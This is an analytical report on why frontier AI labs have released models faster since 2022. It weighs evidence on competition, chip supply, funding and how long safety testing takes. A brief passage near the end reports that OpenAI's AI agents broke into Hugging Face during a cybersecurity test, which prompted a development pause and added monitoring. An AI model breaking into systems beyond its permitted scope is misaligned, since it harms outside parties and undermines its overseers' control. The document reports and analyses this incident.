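Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the Han model on people. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

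The player with the most steps won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

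Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Among the 338 participants in the main regressions, the share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both risk groups, and the choice of gamble had no significant effect.

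The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after adjusting for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. In the 10% group, 69% of participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The positive findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that weren't predicted in advance. The clearest is that people tended to copy their opponents. In one regression, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. However, some pairs may have been more aggressive throughout, which would look like copying. The analysis planned in advance allows for such differences between pairs. Its estimate of copying is smaller and just misses statistical significance.

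The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

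The experiment also can't show whether competition makes people take more risks. Every participant had exactly one rival and the same prize for winning, so there is no comparison group with less competition. Some participants might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, since it paid more in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han list the constant competition as a limitation but still suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. The investment game run by Anderson and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because it compared the same people with and without rivals.

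### What each cause predicts

Competition, chips, money and reasoning training should each have affected releases differently. The table shows what to expect if each were the main cause of the speed-up.

| Main cause | Timing | Clustering of releases | Holding time | Differences between labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Early releases within weeks of a threat, faster development only after months | Launches within days of a rival's | Shorter, especially when a rival is close | Largest speed-up at labs with the most to lose by coming second |
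| Chips | Gradual, in step with deliveries, starting before ChatGPT | Little, except over several months after a new generation of chips | Little change | Largest speed-up at labs that add the most chips, unless they use them to train bigger models |
| Money | Some months after large investments | Around a lab's own fundraising or stock-market listing | Shorter while a lab is raising money | Largest speed-up at labs that depend on outside investors |
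| Reasoning training | From late 2024, after each lab adopts it | Labs speed up in the same period, but not on the same days | No change, or longer if new abilities need testing | Speed-up only at labs that use it, whatever their rivals do |

The time between finishing a model and releasing it should be the most useful of these tests, because chips and reasoning training give a lab little reason to shorten it. But labs seldom disclose when they finished a model.

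Clusters of launches are easier to see but can arise by chance. In the first half of 2026, the seven labs in Segreto's count together released a model every 8 days on average. If they had chosen their dates at random, nearly half of all launches would still have fallen within three days of another lab's. In 2023, when the average gap between releases was 38 days, only about one in eight would have, so a cluster from that year is stronger evidence of a race than one from 2026.

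Competition is also the hardest of the four explanations to refute, because it can account for a delayed speed-up as well as an immediate one. The 16 months between ChatGPT and OpenAI's first improvement on GPT-4 are consistent with a delayed effect of competition, but also with growth in chips or investment. Deciding between these explanations requires more than release dates. It requires evidence of what managers changed after November 2022 and whether they did so because of a rival.

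## How ChatGPT came to be launched, and how rivals reacted

OpenAI's managers ordered the launch of ChatGPT only about two weeks before it happened. People who knew about the decision have told reporters that the managers feared a rival would launch first. These accounts are the most direct evidence that competition has moved a release date, and they suggest that AI companies were already racing each other before ChatGPT's release.

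### Two weeks in November

The most detailed account is Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Inside Retail republished in full. It relies mainly on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. In 2022 some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's best models, while John Schulman, a co-founder, was working separately on a chat interface. Managers considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

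Kevin Roose had reported much the same in February 2023, in a New York Times column that Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Three people with knowledge of OpenAI told Roose that the company had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. Some executives then began to worry that other companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots first. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. Staff therefore updated an unreleased chatbot that OpenAI had built on an improved GPT-3. They launched it 13 days after getting the order, so the order came around 17 November.

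Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) also reports the rumours, but adds that Anthropic wasn't planning to release anything soon. If so, OpenAI hurried to beat a launch that wasn't imminent, as firms can in economic models of pre-emption.

Forbes gave a different explanation in February 2023, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). It reported that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. OpenAI changed course in November because those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and because products like Stable Diffusion, another firm's image generator, had set off a boom in AI. The passage doesn't mention Anthropic, but the two explanations are compatible. The failure of the other tools would explain why OpenAI went back to the chatbot, and the rumours would explain why it allowed only two weeks.

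The evidence that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in haste is stronger than the evidence for why it did so. Two former OpenAI directors testified about the launch in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Helen Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch that nobody had told it about, as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported. Neither is a neutral witness, since Toner had voted to fire Altman in 2023 and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but Musk's claims were about OpenAI's shift from charity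 to business, so the verdict doesn't settle how the launch came about.

Managers might also have left the board out because they thought the launch was unimportant. Many employees didn't notice that ChatGPT had come out, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2023). Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Altman's announcement called it an early demo. Hindsight is therefore a problem with all the later accounts, because people now remember the launch as the start of a race, when most of them thought at the time that they were releasing a minor experiment.

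Reuters' sources spoke more than three years after the launch, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to go public first and each had reason to care how the story was told. Some of these sources may also have spoken to Roose, so the two reports may rest on fewer than seven witnesses. Roose's column is stronger evidence of motive because it appeared two months after the launch, before Anthropic had released a product, and already mentioned the fear of being upstaged.

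If these accounts are right, the rumours led OpenAI to release its chatbot at the end of November 2022, three to four months earlier than the planned date of March 2023. The chatbot used an older model while OpenAI kept working on its best one, GPT-4, which came out in March as planned.

### Models waiting in 2022

In 2022, Anthropic was holding back Claude, and Google was holding back a chatbot model called LaMDA. OpenAI also held back GPT-4 from August, partly because it feared starting a race.

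Sources disagree about when Anthropic finished training Claude. Reuters, citing Anthropic, reports that the company trained the first version in early 2022. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *TIME*, writes that Anthropic had just finished training it that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Both may be right if Anthropic kept training the model after the first version. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so it held the model for about a year by Reuters's date, or six or seven months by Perrigo's. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* states that selected safety researchers had access from 2022.

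Amodei said in a podcast interview, reported by NDTV, that Anthropic held Claude back because releasing it might "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Employees discussed the question on Slack that summer, according to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026). Some feared that a successful Claude would push other labs to rush out their own chatbots with less testing.

This account makes Amodei look good, and his company markets itself on safety. But it is more believable because the decision hurt Anthropic commercially. Amodei thinks the company probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. Anthropic may also have had practical reasons to wait. It had about 50 employees, and even OpenAI, with around 375, could not keep ChatGPT running without frequent outages.

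It is much less clear whether holding Claude back slowed the race, because Anthropic withheld the model from the public but did not keep it secret from OpenAI. Amodei said on a podcast quoted by NDTV that the world "gained a few months", and told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

If Claude would have set off the same race as ChatGPT did, releasing it immediately would have started that race around the end of August 2022, by Perrigo's dates. If OpenAI had heard nothing about Claude, it might have kept to its plan and launched a chatbot in March 2023, more than six months later. Instead it launched ChatGPT after three months. By this rough estimate, holding Claude back delayed the race by a few months, but the rumours removed about half the delay that complete secrecy would have achieved. The estimate fails if OpenAI would have revived its chatbot in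 November anyway, which is possible on the Forbes account.

Google had waited longest to release a chatbot. It announced LaMDA in May 2021 and later invited several authors, including the novelist Robin Sloan, to test a writing tool based on it, according to Fortune (2023). Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) judged that Google's internal progress had matched or exceeded OpenAI's, but that Google was more cautious about releasing its work because of possible harms. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because it makes its money from advertising around search results and a good chatbot gives people less reason to search.

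Before ChatGPT, competition delayed some releases and sped up others. OpenAI and Anthropic held models longer partly because they were afraid of starting a race, but OpenAI released its chatbot earlier because it was afraid of falling behind. The rivalry grew out of arguments among people who knew each other. A press article reprinted in Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023) describes how disputes over the dangers of AI led its founders to split off and form new, competing labs. This competition was already under way when ChatGPT launched, and was partly responsible for it.

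### The rush of early 2023

After ChatGPT's success, a lab that had held back a model to avoid starting a race had little to gain by waiting, because the race had already started. Amodei described Anthropic's decision to release Claude this way. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), which drew on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, reported that other companies had worried about rogue chatbots and legal trouble but gave those worries less weight after ChatGPT.

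Microsoft, which had just increased its investment in OpenAI, was the first big company to respond in public. On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, it presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Neuron Makers quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, speaking about Google to *The Verge* that day: "I want people to know that we made them dance".

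Microsoft could release the new Bing ten weeks after ChatGPT because it didn't have to develop a frontier model, which takes far longer. It confirmed in March that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, so the new work was connecting an existing model to a search engine. Some of the public were therefore using GPT-4 about five weeks before OpenAI officially released it.

Some evidence suggests that the companies also skipped safety checks. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that OpenAI's directors learned that Microsoft had released a version of a model without the safety board's approval. That report links this to the release of "ChatGPT-4", but Daily Journal's report of the same day's testimony refers to ChatGPT, so it is unclear which release Toner meant or when it happened.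 Even a firm date would not show that Microsoft was hurrying because of Google.

Google responded with a chatbot called Bard. The company had declared its "code red" in December, and Roose reported that it was fast-tracking more than a dozen AI tools. In a video Google released in February, Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply. At a staff meeting on 2 March, one employee called the launch "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, disagreed and pointed out that Google had worked on AI for a long time, as Mollman (2023) recounts in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*.

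The employee and Pichai could both be right, because Google hurried to launch a model it already had. Bard, which Google opened to the public on 21 March, ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had announced almost two years earlier. Nadella gained from portraying Microsoft as the company that forced Google to act, and Pichai gained from denying that Google had panicked, so the dates and the age of the models are more reliable than either chief executive's description.

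Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the same day as GPT-4, but it was in less of a hurry than the date suggests. Singh writes that a handful of partners had already been testing the model for months, including the workspace company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

The table shows what each company already had when ChatGPT came out and what it still had to do. It also includes Google's Gemini, which took much longer.

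| Release | What existed in November 2022 | What was new | Weeks after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, 7 February 2023 | GPT-4, fully trained | Connection to a search engine | 10 |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | The trained model and a plan to release it in early 2023 | The last months of safety work | 15 |
| Claude, 14 March 2023 | At least a first version | Further testing, including trials with partners | 15 |
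| Bard, 21 March 2023 | LaMDA, announced in May 2021 | A smaller version and a public product | 16 |
| Gemini, 6 December 2023 | Earlier models and research at two separate Google groups | A new model | 53 |

All four releases in the first four months after ChatGPT's launch relied on models or research that predated it, and only some of them clearly came early because of it. GPT-4 arrived on schedule. The evidence for an earlier release is strongest for Bard, because Google had kept LaMDA from the general public for well over a year and changed its policy within weeks of ChatGPT's success. Claude was probably released early too, since Amodei has said that Anthropic was free to release it once the race had started. Bing is harder to judge without knowing when Microsoft had planned to launch it.

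These releases used up most of the labs' backlog, which helps to explain why nobody improved on GPT-4 for about a year afterwards.

### Slower changes

The best-documented change in how a lab developed its next models took place at Google. In April 2023, the company merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. According to Axios, Google turned DeepMind from a research-oriented think tank into a unit focused on products during this period.

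The timing and the new focus on products suggest that ChatGPT was an important reason for the merger. But Google had other reasons to combine the groups. Training large models was becoming more expensive, and the two teams were using chips and researchers on overlapping work.

Gemini, the merged group's first major family of models, came out in December 2023. Unlike Bard, it was largely new work. But it is hard to say whether Google developed it faster than it would have otherwise. Google had been building language models for years and would have trained another one anyway, and merging two large groups can slow them down at first. Gemini also failed to match GPT-4, although OpenAI had finished training that model more than a year earlier.

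The clearest sign of a lasting change at OpenAI is how long it held models before release, while the evidence from its safety reviews is less clear. Toner testified that the company released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one, according to Local News Matters. Altman may have been right, since the update scored no higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index and so may have added little new risk. Toner also said that the review body's procedures had become "less slapdash" over time, which doesn't suggest that competition was steadily weakening them.

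The accounts from 2023 are therefore good evidence that competition changed what managers ordered, but much weaker evidence that it shortened the time needed to build a model. Google has not published an internal schedule from before ChatGPT, which would help settle the second question by showing when the company had expected to finish its next big model.

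## Later launches that were timed against rivals

Reporters have documented several launches since 2023 that OpenAI timed with a rival in mind. GPT-5.2, launched in December 2025, is the only one for which anyone reported both the original launch date and the revised one. The two dates were at most three weeks apart, and OpenAI disputes that a rival had anything to do with the change.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

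Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025, and it topped several rankings. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, delaying other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) quotes Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, explaining that OpenAI uses code reds to focus staff on a single goal, so the term is less dramatic than it sounds.

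Four days later, Warren reported in The Verge (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 ‘code red’ response to Google is coming next week*) that GPT-5.2 was ready and that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, had moved its launch from later in December to the 9th. It came out on the 11th.

Warren gave the original date only as "later in December", so OpenAI brought the launch forward by 20 days at most. A week or so is more likely, because few companies launch a major product between Christmas and New Year.

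OpenAI's managers gave a different account. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Max Schwarzer, who led post-training, said that OpenAI had talked about "this specific week" many months earlier (VentureBeat). Executives also denied that the model was a response to Gemini 3 (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

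Simo was probably right about the code red. Outside companies had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", so Kahn infers that OpenAI had finished the model before Altman declared the code red. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman had already promised a new reasoning model for the following week in the code red memo.

Gemini 3 could still have moved the date, because it came out two weeks before the code red and OpenAI's managers had time to change their plans in between. Schwarzer's statement contradicts Warren's account most directly, but even these two could both be true if OpenAI had discussed several possible weeks. Warren wrote that the company's launch dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements.

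Warren's sources missed the launch date by only two days, so they evidently knew the current schedule, but they may not have known the earlier one. OpenAI's managers certainly knew both, but they had reasons to deny hurrying. The company faced several lawsuits over harm to users, including one filed on launch day. Warren's account seems more likely than not to be right, partly because it appeared before OpenAI had to defend the date in public.

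Some employees also wanted more time to improve the model, but executives overruled them, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted. This is good evidence of pressure to launch, but it doesn't show that executives moved the launch date earlier. They could have refused a delay and kept to a date they had chosen months before.

If fear of Gemini 3 did move the launch, that fear was exaggerated, like the rumours about Anthropic in 2022. Altman told CNBC on launch day that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025).

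The timing of GPT-5.2 had little effect on the pace of releases. It came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, which launched on 12 November according to 9to5Mac, and 56 days before OpenAI's next clear improvement. If OpenAI had waited until 31 December to launch GPT-5.2, these gaps would have been 49 and 36 days. Both pairs add up to 85 days, so moving one launch changes the gaps on either side of it but not their average.

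There is also no sign that Gemini 3 made OpenAI build GPT-5.2 faster. VentureBeat gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest information in its training data, as 31 August 2025. OpenAI can't have finished training before then, so it released the model less than 15 weeks after training ended, compared with up to seven months for GPT-4. Gemini 3 can explain at most three weeks of that difference.

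### The day before Google's conference

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference (Fortune, 2024). Unnamed insiders later said that OpenAI chose the date to take attention away from Google (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*). OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

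OpenAI released GPT-4o in anticipation of a rival's launch, whereas it released GPT-5.2 in reaction to one. It knew what Google was planning and when. Nobody has reported when GPT-4o would have come out otherwise. Safety staff pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who had sometimes delayed launches to give them more time. This time she told them the date could not change. Google's conference was therefore probably the reason they didn't get an extension, which could have been days or weeks.

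A fixed date can also change what a lab releases. According to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders agreed in April 2024 that if tests of GPT-4o found anything alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the safety team had already tested. This fallback would have let OpenAI keep its date even if the newest version wasn't fit for release, so launching on time is weak evidence that development went to plan.

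Kahn and colleagues describe a similar rush to release o1 in September 2024, though this one was aimed mainly at investors. One source told them that Altman wanted to release o1 almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, to prove to potential investors that the company still led the field. Staff were still refining the model weeks after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the release and described the testing as rigorous.

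That account is hard to reconcile with Buck and Anders's estimate that OpenAI held o1 for about ten months before releasing it. Both could be right if Buck and Anders counted from an early version of the model and Altman's push began when the release version was ready.

### Replies to DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests at a far lower price. A week later, Sam Altman praised it in a post on X and added, "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

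Lab heads rarely say publicly that they will change their release schedule because of a rival. But Altman didn't say which releases he meant or how much earlier they would come. BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled in December. A smaller version, o3-mini, came out four days after the post. That is too little time to build a model, so R1 could have affected only its release date. The full o3 followed on 16 April, 79 days after the post. Without OpenAI's earlier plans for the two models, it's impossible to tell from these dates whether either came out early, or by how much.

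Altman had other reasons to make the promise. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 January and 27 January, the day of the post, as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. OpenAI depended on investors who believed in expensive models, and Altman could easily promise that better ones were coming soon.

Anthropic seemed to be responding to a Chinese rival when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, a few days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Opus 5 overtook Kimi K3 to top the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking based on tests of reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge. The paper presents the release as a competitive response, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic had been holding the model back.

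Anthropic had little need to hurry. Kimi K3 had entered the same ranking in third place, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5. Anthropic must also have finished Opus 5, or nearly finished it, before Kimi K3 came out.

A lab can also respond within days without keeping a reserve. Simo told reporters that OpenAI works on several versions of its models at a time. A lab that does this will often have one close to release when a rival launches. That model would be a reserve only if the lab had finished it and was holding it back. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the case without knowing when training and testing ended.

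### What OpenAI cut to save time

To launch sooner at short notice, a lab has to shorten the work that follows training, which at OpenAI included safety testing. The Washington Post reported that testers completed their evaluations of GPT-4o in a single week. Kahn and colleagues say it took nine days, and one of their sources described working days of more than 20 hours.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that a week had been enough but that the timing was "squeezed". The team had spent several weeks rehearsing and had human evaluators ready in different cities. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI also promised to allow more time in future.

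The original tests may have missed how persuasive GPT-4o was. According to a source cited by Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's own limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI blamed a flaw in the later tests and stood by its original rating of medium risk.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing times had fallen more generally. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight OpenAI employees or outside testers told the paper that they now had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated one current tester's description of this as "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that the sources attributed the change to competition from Meta, Google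 and xAI. The many outlets that covered the story all relied on the Financial Times, so their agreement adds no evidence.

The complaints also covered which models OpenAI tested. It had run some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved before a model is final. It had also promised to give models extra training on dangerous subjects to see how far someone could misuse them, but had done so only with older, less capable ones. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Automation could shorten testing even at a lab with no rivals, but it doesn't explain why testers found the tests less thorough.

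Comparing GPT-4's six months with o3's few days also exaggerates the fall in holding time. The six months included retraining, while the few days cover only the time testers had to evaluate a model, not the whole wait before release. OpenAI waited 117 days after unveiling o3 to release it, though it may have kept training the model during that time.

More recently, OpenAI has slowed down. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In August, it found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Its new monitoring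 adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

If the pause delayed Astra by the full two weeks, the 56-day gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would otherwise have been 42 days. The account of the pause is OpenAI's own, published after an embarrassing incident. If it is accurate, a safety concern lengthened Astra's development by about as much as competition reportedly shortened the wait for GPT-5.2.

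### Telling a reaction from a coincidence

Launches are now so frequent that many will come soon after a rival's by chance. If labs released 50 models a year on random dates, each release would have a 358 in 365 chance of falling outside a given week. The chance that all 50 did would be (358/365)^50, or 38%. There would therefore be a 62% chance of at least one release in the week after any event, even if no lab were reacting to it.

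The table gives the same calculation for other periods and release rates. By Segreto's count, the seven leading labs together released about 10 models in 2023 and 25 in 2025, and were releasing them at a rate of nearly 50 a year in the first half of 2026.

| Releases a year | On a given day | In a given week | In a given two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 18% | 32% |
| 25 | 7% | 38% | 62% |
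| 50 | 13% | 62% | 86% |

The odds of a coincidental launch are lower if only one lab is counted. Even so, if Anthropic had ignored Moonshot and kept to its average gap of 29 days, it would have had about a one in four chance of launching a model in the week after Kimi K3. Opus 5's quick release is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was reacting to Moonshot.

GPT-4o's launch date is less likely to have been a coincidence. OpenAI launched it the day before Google's conference, and insiders said the conference was the reason for the date. OpenAI's releases in 2024 were 103 days apart on average, so a randomly timed launch would have had about a 1% chance of falling on that day.

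A proper test of whether companies timed launches against rivals would look at many launches and set its rules in advance, because choosing launches for their close timing would bias the result. Suppose the test covered 20 major launches in a period when rivals made 50 releases a year. By chance, a rival's launch should follow about 12 of the 20 within a week. If 17 or more were followed that quickly, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that many only about 2% of the time.

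This calculation assumes that launch dates are random and independent, which they aren't. Labs avoid weekends and holidays, and a lab that has just released a model is unlikely to release another the next day. A better method is to shift each lab's whole list of real launch dates by a random number of weeks. This preserves the days of the week and the gaps between the lab's own launches but breaks any link with its rivals' dates. A researcher can repeat this a thousand times and compare the real number of close launches with the simulated numbers. If the real number is higher than in 95% of the simulations, the clustering probably isn't due to chance.

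Even then, something other than rivalry might cause the clusters, such as a conference that several labs attend. The order of launches helps to test for rivalry. If labs react to surprises, they should launch more often just after a rival does than just before. If they try to launch first, as with GPT-4o, the extra launches should come just before events that rivals have announced.

Same-day launches are rarer and so more informative. If OpenAI and Anthropic chose release dates at random, at their 2026 rates they would release models on the same day about once every three years, or once every two years if they used only weekdays. It happened twice in six months. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.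 Two cases are too few to prove much, and gpt-oss wasn't a flagship. Even a deliberate same-day launch may require a lab to move a finished model's release by only a few days.

### Whether an earlier release pays

In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) examined whether open-source developers benefit from releasing models early. They studied 66,935 models on Hugging Face adapted from 805 base models, all from 2024. For each adapted model, they measured how long after its base model it came out, how many others based on the same model came out that week, and how many likes it had received from users.

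Later models received fewer likes, with an estimated drop of about 3% for each month of delay, after adjusting for how often people had downloaded the model and its base. Doubling the number of competing models in the same week was associated with about 4.5% fewer likes. Longer delays were associated with fewer likes in 11 of the 12 monthly groups of base models, and more crowded weeks were in 10.

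The penalty for delay may partly result from how likes were counted. Liu and colleagues counted all the likes each model had collected by 3 February 2026, so earlier models had had more time to collect them. Adjusting for downloads, which also build up over time, may only partly correct for this.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their study measures popularity, not how good or safe the models are. They measured the delay from the base model's release, so the study doesn't show how long anyone worked on an adaptation or whether competition made them finish sooner.

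None of these results applies directly to frontier labs. Adapting someone else's model is cheap compared with training a new one, and a frontier lab needs paying customers more than likes. The penalty for being late may be small on Hugging Face, but it could be large or nonexistent for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Liu and colleagues took their approach from Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's study of structural biology, which is more relevant to how fast people work. Hill and Stein found that the most promising projects attracted more competing teams, who finished faster but did lower-quality work. They could measure quality directly, using standard checks on the teams' published protein structures. A similar study of frontier labs would need data on when each lab began and finished its models, and how good they were at each stage.

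## Whether more AI chips explain faster releases

To keep releasing models frequently for years, labs have to finish them more often, and the simplest way to do that would be to use more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023. But OpenAI used much of that power to train bigger models and serve more users, which doesn't make the next release come sooner.

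### How fast computing power has grown

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The A100, Nvidia's previous main AI chip, counts as about a third of a unit. The measure compares chips' rated top speeds, so it is only a rough guide to how much work they do in practice.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The data cover Nvidia from the start of 2022 and Google from the end of that year, but other makers only from 2024. Epoch AI thinks the missing makers were too small to affect the growth rate much. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that computing power from Nvidia chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019 (2.2 to 2.5).

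The 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that growth sped up after ChatGPT. The 3.3 is the growth in quarterly sales across all chip makers. The 2.3 figure tracks the total Nvidia computing power in operation, after subtracting chips that have probably failed, and relies on a list of known data centres that covers only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales.

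The quarterly sales figures are a better place to look for a break. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's AI chips. The estimates for 2022 are the least certain. The true figure for April–June 2022 could be from about 55,000 to 93,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2023, the margin is less than 20% either way.

| Nvidia sales | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 |
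| July–September 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 |
| October–December 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 |
| January–March 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 |
| April–June 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 |
| July–September 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 |
| October–December 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 |

Sales of computing power were nearly flat in 2022 and rose almost sixfold in 2023. In October 2026, Epoch AI found the same pattern across all makers, with quarterly additions growing roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.3-fold figure is therefore an average of exceptional growth in 2023 and slower, though still fast, growth in several other years.

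The older series has no such break. In that series, Nvidia computing power in operation grew 2.6-fold in 2022, 1.7-fold in 2023 and 2.8-fold in 2024. A surge in sales takes time to show up in the total because buyers have to install the chips and the new chips add to a large existing stock. The two series also give different figures for how much Nvidia sold in 2022. The surge is still probably real, since Nvidia's AI sales in dollars more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

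World totals don't determine how much computing power any one lab has. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Power use roughly tripled each year, but newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI estimates from these figures that computing power roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.74 million. The last figure could be between 1.25 and 2.19 million. A second method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), based on OpenAI's cloud bills, gives a higher figure for 2024 and growth of only about 3.2-fold in 2025.

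The total AI computing power in operation worldwide about tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing power could grow faster than that because OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the total. A lab with such a small share can get more chips by outbidding other users, if it has the money. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026, when the price of renting chips rose by about 30%. So the number of chips a lab has depends partly on how hard it competes.

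### How much of the surge came from ChatGPT

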